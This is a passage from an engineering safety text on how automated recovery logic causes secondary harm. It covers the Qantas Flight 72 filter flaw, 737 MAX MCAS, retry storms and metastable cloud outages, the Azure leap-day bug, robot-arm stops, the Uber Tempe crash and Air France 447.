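1. They compared all three with one another.
2. If the values agreed, they used the average of units 1 and 2.
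3. If unit 1 or unit 2 deviated significantly from the others, they stopped using the live average and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds.
4. If the deviation lasted for more than a second without a break, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
5. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were up, they went back to the live average.

Together, the two time limits kept the false value from reaching the controls. If a fault lasted, the computers would reject the unit after one second, before the hold ended. If it was brief, it would be over by the time the computers read the live data again.

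A pair of brief faults could get past both limits, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) explains in its final report. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) found that the software could not cope with spikes from a single unit that came 1.2 seconds apart. The sequence ran like this:

| Seconds after the first spike | Data from unit 1 | What the flight computers do |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Normal | Use the live average of units 1 and 2 |
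| 0 | First spike | Detect the deviation and hold the last good average |
| Less than 1 | Back to normal | Go on holding, with no reason to reject the unit |
| 1.2 | Second spike | End the hold and take the live average, spike included |
| Just after 1.2 | Still false, or normal again | Command the nose down |

Suppose the true angle was 2 degrees and the second spike from unit 1 read 50. The average of units 1 and 2 would be 26 degrees, which would look like an extreme stall. Units 2 and 3 would both read 2 degrees, but the computers used unit 3 only for comparison. If they had taken the middle of the three values, they would have got the right angle, because one wrong value cannot lie between two that agree.

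### Two minutes of spikes, then a dive

Unit 1 began sending false values at 04:40:26 Universal Time, affecting every flight parameter it supplied. Many arose because its processor attached one parameter's value to another's label, so that an altitude, for example, could be labelled as an angle. The unit marked the false air data as valid, and its self-tests could not detect this kind of error. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault, though it could not rule out a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip.

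The autopilot disconnected and the crew received a stream of mostly spurious warnings. Two minutes later, at 04:42:27, two spikes occurred at the critical interval, and the computers pitched the aircraft down with a command that lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft reached a maximum of about 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet, according to the ATSB's interim report, *In-flight upset* (2009). A weaker pitch-down followed at 04:45:08, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport, Learmonth in Western Australia.

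The manoeuvre injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 needed hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts undone. They and the people standing had far more injuries, and worse ones, than those who were strapped in.

This was a *false alarm*, since the aircraft was nowhere near a stall, and all the injuries were secondary harm because they would not have happened if the automation had left the controls alone. The filter made things worse only in comparison with a better filter, such as one that ignored unit 1 for as long as the other two units agreed. An A330 with no filter would have been exposed to the first spike as well as the second.

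### Within the permitted probability

Airliner certification rules limit how often a failure may occur, based on how bad its effects would be. The ATSB classed the flaw's effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because it judged that the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse than it did on Flight 72. That flight was also the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, so the flaw was rare enough to meet the limit for a hazardous effect.

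Certification guidance commonly puts that limit at about one occurrence in ten million flight hours, so two such accidents in 28 million hours would still have been within it. An aircraft can therefore meet the rules and still, very occasionally, injure more than a hundred people through its own recovery logic. Regulators accept this risk deliberately, because no system this complex can have a failure rate of zero, and demanding one would mean banning protective systems that prevent far more harm than they cause.

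The finding is less reassuring than it may seem, partly because it relies on one event. If such accidents happen at random, one in 28 million hours is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in a billion hours to one in five million, and the upper end of that range exceeds the limit. The finding depends even more on the severity class. The usual limit for catastrophic effects is about one in a billion hours, so if the ATSB had judged that the flaw could bring an aircraft down, the observed rate would have been roughly 36 times the limit.

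Nobody had calculated the probability of this failure in advance. Airbus used peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations when it developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, but none of them uncovered the flaw. The ATSB concluded that this work had not fully considered the effects of frequent data spikes from one unit. The failure rate still met the requirement, largely because the faulty data were so rare, with three known cases in over 128 million hours of operation of that model of unit.

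### The flights on which the filter worked

The ATSB called the filter "generally very effective", with good reason. Airbus told the investigators that the filter would stop single spikes, values that drifted steadily away from the truth, and most sequences of several spikes. The record of only one known upset in 28 million hours also supports this, although in most of those hours all three units presumably agreed, so there was nothing to filter.

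More telling evidence comes from two other flights by the same airline, on which the same data fault occurred but the aircraft did not pitch down. The first, in September 2006, involved the same aircraft and the same unit that later failed on Flight 72. The second, in December 2008, involved a different A330. A procedure that Airbus issued after the accident may have helped the December crew, but in 2006 nobody knew that the flaw existed.

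Flight 72 also provides some evidence for the filter. Unit 1 sent many spikes, and the investigators' preliminary analysis linked only two of the angle-of-attack spikes to the pitch-downs. The filter evidently kept the others from affecting the controls. Johnson and colleagues would subtract the harm from the filter's two failures from the benefit of its successes, and the benefit would almost certainly still be much larger. Removing the filter would have been a poor response to the accident, and Airbus redesigned it instead. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, false data from any one of the three units can no longer affect the result.

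### What a single-fault design leaves out

ATR and the A330's filter were both correct responses to a single fault. If one engine fails and the other is undamaged, increasing the throttle on both keeps the aircraft climbing. Holding the old value for 1.2 seconds prevents a single brief spike from endangering the aircraft. ATR became harmful when the second engine was also damaged, and the filter became harmful when the same unit sent another spike at the wrong moment.

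Designers have good reason to concentrate on single faults, because two independent faults rarely coincide. If each engine fails independently on one take-off in 100,000, both will fail on the same take-off only once in ten billion. But if ice from the wings also ruins both engines together on one take-off in ten million, double failures are about a thousand times as common as that calculation suggests. Engineers call multiple failures with a shared cause a *common-cause failure*. The FAA draws a similar lesson from Flight 751, warning that ice, rain, birds and other environmental conditions can affect several aircraft systems at once.

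On Flight 72 the faults had a common cause inside one unit. Once the unit had started to send spikes, it went on doing so until somebody switched it off, so one spike made another much more likely. The filter took no account of this. It rejected a unit only after a full second of unbroken disagreement, which meant that a unit could send short spikes for minutes on end and remain trusted after each one. A running count of recent deviations would have given the computers a reason to stop relying on it. (The 737 MAX, in which software repeated a harmful command on the strength of one false sensor, is a more serious case of a fault that does not go away.)

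Testing every combination of faults in advance is not practical. A system with 100 possible single faults has 4,950 possible pairs, and for some pairs the timing matters as well. The two spikes on Flight 72 would have been harmless if the second had ended before the hold did, so even a test with two spikes could easily have missed the flaw. The section on assurance covers how engineers can choose which combinations to test.

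A design can also make some combinations irrelevant. The new A330 filter works regardless of how many spikes a faulty unit sends or how far apart they are, because no value from a single unit can affect the result. ATR could have had similar protection if each throttle lever had moved separately and the system had left a surging engine alone. Even then, it would have increased power on the damaged left engine. The redesigned filter has a similar limit, since three-way comparison works only while at least two units are right.

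## Recovery that repeats or spreads the fault: the 737 MAX, retries and cloud repair

The false dive commands on Qantas Flight 72 lasted only seconds, and the aircraft landed. A recovery action can do much more damage if it starts again each time somebody corrects it, or if it carries the fault to equipment that was working. On one Boeing 737 MAX flight, software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and everyone aboard died. Programs that repeat failed requests can keep an online service down for hours after the original problem has gone, and automatic repair can spread a software bug from server to server.

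### How MCAS kept pushing the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose by turning the *horizontal stabiliser*, the small wing at the tail, an adjustment that pilots call *trim*. Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explained that MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It then worked as follows:

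1. The angle-of-attack sensor in use reports a value above a threshold.
2. MCAS turns the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about ten seconds.
3. A pilot presses the trim switches on the control wheel to bring the nose back up. This stops MCAS and resets it.
4. The pilot releases the switches. If the sensor still reports a high angle five seconds later, MCAS returns to step 2.

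With a working sensor, the cycle ends because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, and MCAS then returns the stabiliser to its original position. But a faulty sensor can keep reporting a high angle whatever the aircraft does. The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any given flight, so it could not detect a false reading by comparing the two.

Each activation also moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, according to the FAA (2020). The effects could therefore add up. Suppose the stabiliser has 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel available, each activation moves it 2.5 degrees, and the pilot reverses 2 degrees each time. Half a degree is left over after each correction, and the stabiliser reaches its limit on the fifth activation. A pilot who never touched the trim switches would have faced only one activation, because only the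 switches reset the system.

MCAS was designed to aid handling, not to respond to breakdowns. But it responded automatically to a reported hazard, and in both fatal accidents that hazard did not exist, so both are *false alarm* cases.

### Two flights with the same bad sensor

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report, compares the next two flights.

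On the flight to Jakarta that night, MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes and 40 seconds before the crew found a way to stop it. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by turning a wheel by hand and landed safely.

The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. Neither crew had learned about MCAS in training, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose up after each MCAS activation, but when he handed control to the first officer, he did not mention how much trimming it needed. The next activation lowered the trim setting from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. After further activations,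 the pull on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The night flight is unusually good evidence of what would have happened without MCAS, because the aircraft and the false reading were the same. The crews differed, and the night captain knew about the new sensor. But after his crew disabled the electric trim, they flew to their destination with a false stall warning shaking the control column all the way. The deaths on Flight 610 were almost certainly secondary harm, meaning they would not have happened if MCAS had left the stabiliser alone.

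After the accident, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that the nose-down movements could repeat until the crew used the cutout switches. Four months later, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a false reading from its left sensor, killing 157 people. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation. The crew used the cutout switches after two activations, but by then the stabiliser was far out of position and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand in time. They apparently reconnected the electric trim and used it briefly, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

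The NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew, who had not trimmed enough and had left the engines at take-off power. The NTSB believed the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. That may be right, but the pilots did not escape the cycle even though the bulletin had correctly described it to them.

### Why Boeing judged repetition no worse than one activation

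Boeing had considered unwanted MCAS activation during certification and classed it as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification excused the company from more detailed failure analysis and allowed the system to depend on a single sensor. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated a movement of only 0.6 degrees, the limit in an early design, and had never simulated 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. (The NTSB material attached to Sumwalt's testimony records another simulator evaluation after Boeing raised the limit, so the accounts may conflict on the size of the movement. Neither describes a test of repetition.)

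Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each unwanted movement. Each activation would then start from the same position, but if the corrections fall slightly short, each one starts from a worse position than the last, and the pilots have less time and attention left.

The simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the false stall warning or the conflicting speed and altitude readings that the bad sensor would also have caused. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, as guidance allowed. The captain of the night crew did pull back on the column within three seconds, but the crew took more than three minutes to understand the problem.

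### What the redesign changed

The FAA required three changes to MCAS before the aircraft could return to service. The software now uses both sensors. It activates once when the angle of attack is high, and cannot activate again until the angle has returned to a low value. It also stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose the ability to raise the nose with the control column.

The changes protect against different mistakes. Comparing the two sensors protects against a false reading from one of them, but both can be wrong at once. If they are, the limit on activations keeps the system from activating repeatedly, and the limit on movement lets the pilots overcome the activation that does occur.

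MCAS has only two sensors to compare, so when they disagree, the computers cannot determine which one is right. The redesigned A330 filter can continue after one bad reading because it compares three units. The Washington Post's *FAA gives preliminary approval on design fixes for 737 Max* (2020) reported that a large enough disagreement between the MCAS sensors would disable the system for the rest of the flight. Pilots would then lose the handling aid even if one sensor was working correctly.

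### How retries multiply

Computer programs often retry requests that go unanswered. A retry can repeat an action, such as a payment, and if the server is failing because it is overloaded, every retry also adds to the load.

Large online services consist of many programs that call one another. Suppose a shopping page calls an order service, which calls a stock service, which calls a storage service, which calls a database. Each caller makes up to three attempts before reporting a failure. If the database is down, the storage service calls it three times and reports a failure. The stock service then tries the storage service twice more, bringing the total to nine database calls. Retries by the order service triple that to 27, and retries by the shopping page triple it again to 81.

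In general, *k* attempts at each of *d* layers can turn one request into *k*<sup>*d*</sup> requests at the bottom:

| Attempts per layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

These figures are maximums, because the retries stop as soon as one succeeds. Four layers with three attempts each behave like a single caller that makes up to 81 attempts. If every attempt on the database fails independently with probability *p*, the average number of attempts is (1 − *p*<sup>81</sup>)/(1 − *p*). That is about 1.1 when 10% of attempts fail, 2 when half fail, 10 when 90% fail and 81 when all of them fail. An engineer who watches the system on an ordinary day will therefore see retries add little traffic, because traffic multiplies greatly only when most attempts are failing and the database is least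 able to handle it.

### Why a service can stay down after the cause has gone

Suppose a service can answer 300 requests a second and normally receives 200. A fault cuts its capacity to 100 for one minute. Without retries, about 6,000 requests would pile up, and the service could clear them in the minute after the fault ended.

Now suppose each user's program makes up to three attempts. During the fault, requests wait so long that the programs give up and send them again, and traffic rises towards 600 requests a second. When capacity returns to 300, the service is still receiving twice what it can handle. The queue keeps growing, so even at full speed the service answers almost every request after the program that sent it has stopped waiting, which leads to more retries. Compared with a design without retries, nearly all the disruption after the first two minutes is secondary harm.

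Bronson and colleagues named this pattern a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary shock, the *trigger*, overloads the system, and a feedback loop, the *sustaining effect*, keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. Their framework draws on failures at Facebook, but the paper does not report how often such failures occur.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports for such failures. They describe 22 failures at 11 organisations, including one case from inside Twitter. They conclude that metastable failure caused at least four of the 15 major outages over about a decade at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Retries sustained more than half of the incidents they studied. In an AWS outage in December 2021, for instance, a planned expansion overloaded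 a network, connections timed out, and the retries overloaded it further. The disruption lasted more than nine hours.

These numbers show that the pattern recurs across companies with very different systems and can account for a substantial share of the worst outages at a very experienced company. They do not give a failure rate, because companies publish reports mainly about serious outages, the reports often omit details, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement about some of them.

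Failures can also persist without retries. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second behind a *cache*, a store of recent answers that serves 90% of requests. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 reach the database, which becomes too slow to refill the cache. Restarting the cache, normally a sensible repair, could therefore cause an outage.

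The same paper gives a formula for the load at which a system is safe. In the simplest case, this is the system's normal capacity divided by the most that retries can multiply its load. The service in the example can handle 300 requests a second and retries can triple its load, so it will always recover by itself if users send fewer than 100 requests a second. With a multiplier of 81, the safe load falls below four a second. Few companies would pay for so much idle capacity, so operators knowingly run above the safe level and rely on shocks being small or short.

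Once a metastable failure has begun, fixing the trigger is not enough to end it. In over half of the incidents, operators had to turn away some of the traffic, which engineers call *load shedding*. In the example, they would have to cut the original requests from 200 a second to below 100 until the queue cleared, refusing more than half of the users so that the service could recover for all of them.

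Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed the attention to the problem but thought that Bronson and colleagues had overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known about such failures. MCAS partly supports his point, because its cycle also continued after each correction. It was not strictly a metastable failure, though, because the sensor fault that started the cycle never went away.

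### The Azure outage of 29 February 2012

Retries send more work to a component that is already struggling. Automatic repair can instead move the work elsewhere. In February 2012, moving work this way spread a bug through Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure.

Azure ran customers' applications on *virtual machines*, simulated computers that share a physical server. Microsoft later explained that a small program inside each virtual machine created a security certificate when the machine started. The program set the certificate to expire a year later by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. The program could not create the certificate, so it shut down.

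The server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the program, then restarted the virtual machine. After three such timeouts on a virtual machine that had not yet run any customer's code, the server's software classified the hardware as faulty. The controller for that group of about 1,000 servers took the server out of use and began *service healing*, which recreated all its virtual machines on other servers.

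The hardware was not faulty. Virtual machines that had started before 29 February already had valid certificates, so they could have kept running where they were. Moving them meant they had to create new certificates, which they could not do, and after another 75 minutes the controller could declare the servers that had received them faulty. If each server held five virtual machines and they all moved to different servers, one server declared faulty could lead to five more and then to another 25.

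Azure's controller was designed to stop automatic healing and software updates for a whole group of servers when the number of condemned servers in the group reached a threshold, leaving the problem to people. Some groups reached the threshold at 5:15 pm Pacific time, 75 minutes after the bug first took effect. Engineers identified the bug at 6:38 pm. By then some applications had lost virtual machines, but most applications that used several virtual machines were still available with less capacity.

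This was an *own error* case that also involved a wrong diagnosis. Leaving the virtual machines on their original servers would have caused less harm, at least for those already running. Healing would have been better if the hardware had been faulty, and checking whether many servers were failing in the same way at once would have helped show whether it was. A few servers can break on the same evening by chance, but dozens that fail in the same way are much more likely to share a software bug.

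Microsoft said it would detect such failures faster, because the alarm had taken 75 minutes. But faster detection can do harm if the system still makes the wrong diagnosis. With a five-minute timeout, the controller would have marked the first servers as faulty after 15 minutes, and the bug could have spread five times as fast. Microsoft also planned to distinguish software faults from hardware faults, which would make the shorter timeout safer.

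The engineers had repaired most server groups by early the next morning, but seven were partway through an update. To save time, they sent a correction to every server in those groups at once instead of in stages. The correction contained an incompatible network component, which disconnected all the groups' virtual machines, including the healthy ones. People chose this action, so it falls outside the definition of a recovery action, but it shows that a hasty human repair can spread a fault in the same way as an automatic one.

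### When the recovery message or the failover causes the damage

In the AT&T telephone failure of 15 January 1990, call messages from a switch that had just recovered spread the fault to other switches. The long-distance switch, in New York, detected a minor problem, stopped taking calls and reset itself within seconds. When it began sending call messages again, neighbouring switches updated their records to show that it was back. Software that AT&T had recently installed had a flaw in the way it updated these records. If a second message from the recovered switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second of the first, it could corrupt the neighbour's data.

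The neighbour would then reset itself too. When it came back, its messages could disable other switches, including the one that had started the trouble. The network's 114 switches of this kind all ran the same software and shared the flaw, so having many of them gave little protection, just as Azure's healthy servers gave no protection against the certificate bug. For about nine hours, roughly half of attempted calls failed. Engineers stabilised the network by reducing the number of messages between switches.

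Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 involved both repetition and harmful failover. It began when a flaw in Amazon's automation deleted the network address of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. According to Amazon, engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the system that manages the servers behind its virtual machines did not recover when DynamoDB did. That system had to renew connections to so many servers that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to restrict new work and restart parts of the system before it could catch up.

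Later that morning, Amazon began putting new virtual machines into service before their network settings had reached them. The health checks on its load balancers, which share traffic among machines, alternated between failure and success, even where the equipment was sound. The load balancers kept removing machines and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service. Some applications then had too little capacity to handle their traffic.

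Amazon's engineers fixed this part of the problem by turning off automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service. The failover therefore did more harm than leaving the doubtful machines in service would have, though it did not cause the original outage. Amazon said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove during a failover.

### Limits that break the loop, and what they cost

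The simplest protection is to allow fewer attempts and let only one layer retry. If only the shopping page in the earlier example retries, one request can produce at most three database calls instead of 81. But the page is four steps away from the database, so each retry repeats all the work in between and delays the whole request, even after a brief fault that one more database call could have overcome.

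A *retry budget* limits retries to a share of normal traffic. With a budget of 10%, 200 original requests a second become at most 220 in total, which the service with a capacity of 300 can handle. If all four layers have such a budget, together they multiply the load by at most 1.1<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.5. But in a smaller fault, where 30% of requests fail for a moment, the budget allows retries for only a third of them, and users see the rest fail even though a second attempt might have worked.

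With *exponential backoff*, a program waits longer before each new attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Engineers usually randomise the waits, because programs that failed together would otherwise all retry together. If 10,000 programs lose their connection at the same instant and each waits exactly eight seconds, the service receives 10,000 requests at once. If each retries at a random moment within those eight seconds, the service receives about 1,250 requests a second.

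Backoff makes users wait longer. It also only delays attempts and does not reduce their number. If new users keep arriving at 200 a second and each request still leads to three attempts, the service will eventually face 600 attempts a second again, however long the programs wait between them. Backoff works well against a short burst, but a long overload also requires a budget or a cap on retries.

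A *circuit breaker* in the calling program stops all calls to a service when too many recent ones have failed. While the breaker is "open", requests fail immediately without reaching the service. After a pause, the program lets a few test requests through and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. The pause gives the service time to clear its queue, but it also blocks requests that would have succeeded. For example, if a database stores its data on ten servers and one fails, a breaker that opens when 5% of requests fail would cut users off from the nine that still work.

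The redesigned MCAS and Azure's healing threshold both cap the total number of activations, which protects against causes that the designers did not foresee. A limit that resets does not give this protection. Azure allowed three timeouts before it condemned a server, but that count restarted when a virtual machine moved, so it could not have stopped the spread. The healing threshold worked because it counted condemned servers across the whole group. The original MCAS limited each movement to 2.5 degrees, but every use of the trim switches allowed another movement of the same size.

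A cap also stops recovery actions that would have helped. While healing was off, Azure would not have moved virtual machines off a server whose hardware really had failed. A low cap suits a system that can keep running without the automatic action, as most Azure applications did while engineers looked for the bug. If a real hazard can recur within minutes, before people can take over, a low cap may leave the system unprotected.

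## When stopping, waiting or handing over causes the harm

Stopping and calling a person, the usual advice for a system in trouble, can cause harm if the danger continues during the wait. The advice worked for Azure's automatic healing because little got worse while engineers looked for the bug. It works less well for a robot arm that has stopped while pressing on somebody. A moving car gets closer to the hazard while it waits for a person to respond, and when an autopilot disconnects, the pilots must take over an aircraft that cannot stop in midair.

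### Why a stopped robot arm can go on doing harm

Suppose an industrial robot pushes a worker's chest against a steel post, and the controller detects the unexpected resistance and stops the arm. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | How the machine stops | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors is cut at once | Unpowered |
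| 1 | The controller brings the machine to a halt, then cuts the power | Unpowered |
| 2 | The controller brings the machine to a halt and leaves the power on | Powered, holding its position |

The brakes on a robot's joints usually close when the power goes off, because the arm would otherwise sag or fall. The brakes therefore lock the arm in place after a category 0 or 1 stop, and the motors hold it there after a category 2 stop. None of these stops moves the arm away from the worker.

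This hardly matters in a passing impact, where the arm hits somebody who is free to recoil. The force peaks and fades in a fraction of a second, and stopping keeps the arm from following through. In *clamping*, a fixed object behind the person prevents the recoil. Suppose the chest compresses by one millimetre for every 25 newtons, and the arm has pressed it in by six millimetres when it stops. The arm is then pushing with 150 newtons, about the weight of 15 kilograms, and keeps pushing that hard until somebody moves it. Backing off by six millimetres would bring the force to zero.

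A robot can also go limp, with its motors supporting only the arm's own weight so that the worker can push it away, or it can retreat along the path it came by. In 2008 Haddadin, De Luca and colleagues compared such reactions on a lightweight arm, in collisions at up to 2.7 metres a second, and found that the reactions could keep contact forces far below dangerous levels. A heavy industrial arm has much more momentum, so it travels further after the controller reacts.

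Going limp and retreating also carry risks. An arm that goes limp while holding a part heavier than its controller is set for will sink, perhaps onto the person underneath. A retreating arm can hit a second person who has just moved into its path, or drag someone whose sleeve has caught in the gripper. It therefore makes sense for the robot to stop first and back off only if the force persists, since a worker who can step away does not need it to move again.

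If the arm stays locked, somebody else has to free the worker. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has long required a way to move the arm without motor power in an emergency. The rescuer may be within the arm's reach, so an unexpected restart could injure both people. Machinery standards therefore separate resetting a stop from restarting the machine. A reset only permits a restart, and somebody must then command it. The Cruise car had no such separation, and its own software set it moving again.

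### One second without braking: the Uber crash of March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise.

The NTSB found that the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. This makes the crash an *own error* case.

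Uber had written special rules for emergencies, which it defined by two limits on braking. One was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. The other was on how quickly the deceleration could build up, at 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to the maximum. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software did the following:

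1. It held back braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator.
2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits would now prevent the collision, it braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits would not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

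The car therefore never braked hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe the rules played out like this:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path. |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software sees an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it. |
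| 1.2 | 43.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible. Action suppression begins. |
| About 1 | | The operator looks up at the road. |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Action suppression ends. The alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had lost some speed before the impact because the software was slowing it for a planned right turn.

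### What the wait cost

Removing the one-second wait would probably have changed little by itself. The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, so without the wait it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The operator took almost a second to move the wheel after looking up, and about 1.7 seconds to brake, so even an alert at 1.2 seconds would have left her very little time.

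The wait did more harm in combination with the rule against braking to soften a collision, and the limit on how fast braking could build up made matters worse still. A rough calculation separates these effects. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when action suppression began. If it had started braking then, from 43.2 mph, it would have hit her at about these speeds:

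| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 |
| Up to Uber's maximum, building up at the rate Uber then allowed | 35 |
| Up to the same maximum, building up four times as fast | 23 |
| At the maximum from the first instant | 18 |

Under the limit at the time on how quickly braking could build up, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. With the faster build-up Uber adopted after the crash, it would have reduced the speed by about 16 mph, from 39 mph to 23, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at the lower speed.

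The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and nothing determined which command the brakes should follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

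### Why Uber made the car wait

Uber introduced action suppression because it worried about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a nonexistent hazard may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. Those figures show that a test car that brakes suddenly is likely to have another vehicle close behind it, though they don't show that false braking caused any of the collisions.

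The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with withholding braking once a crash had become unavoidable. Withholding braking at that point is hard to defend as a precaution against false alarms, because the software had already checked for a second and confirmed the hazard.

Instead of waiting or braking hard, the car could also have braked at half the maximum while checking whether the hazard was real. This would take about 8 mph off its speed in a second, if the brakes responded at once. If the hazard turned out to be false, the car could speed up again, and a driver behind would have more time to react than if it had braked fully.

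After the crash, Uber shortened the suppression period and then removed it, so the software would brake hard in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the delay had been less necessary than the company thought. But Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph at the time, and false alarms may be more common and more dangerous on a busy road at 45 mph.

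### The person who was supposed to take over

During the one-second wait, the car's main protection was the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

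Her inattention was also a foreseeable result of the job. Research on *automation complacency* has found that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving.

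Uber had put two people in each car. About five months before the crash, it removed the second person, who had recorded unusual events on a laptop and could also have noticed a hazard or an inattentive colleague. Uber rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators. The software therefore relied on the remaining operator to act within one second, without alerting her when that second began, and Uber had little evidence that she was watching.

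### Air France 447: a handover without a diagnosis

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were paying attention when the automation handed them control, and they had far longer than a second to respond. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its *Pitot probes*, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that computers can calculate the airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

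Ice started the trouble, so this is a case of *another's harm*, like the SAS crash. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, recovered the flight recorders almost two years later, so we can separate what the automation did from what the crew did. The times below are counted from when the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds | Automation | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers switch to a backup mode without stall protection. | The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and raises the nose. |
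| 11 | Messages list the systems that have been lost, but not the cause. | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds". |
| About 31 | The left speed display becomes correct again. | The aircraft is still climbing, although the other co-pilot has asked for a descent. |
| 46 | A continuous stall warning begins. | The pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 100 | The measured speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain has just returned from his rest. The pilot flying holds the nose-up command. |
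| About 130 | The speeds become valid and the warning starts again. | The pilot flying has begun to lower the nose. |
| 263 | The recordings end. | |

It was better for the autopilot to disconnect than to keep flying on the false speeds. The speed on the left display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60 in moments, and an automatic system that acted on such a reading could have made a violent correction, as the Qantas computers did with a false angle of attack.

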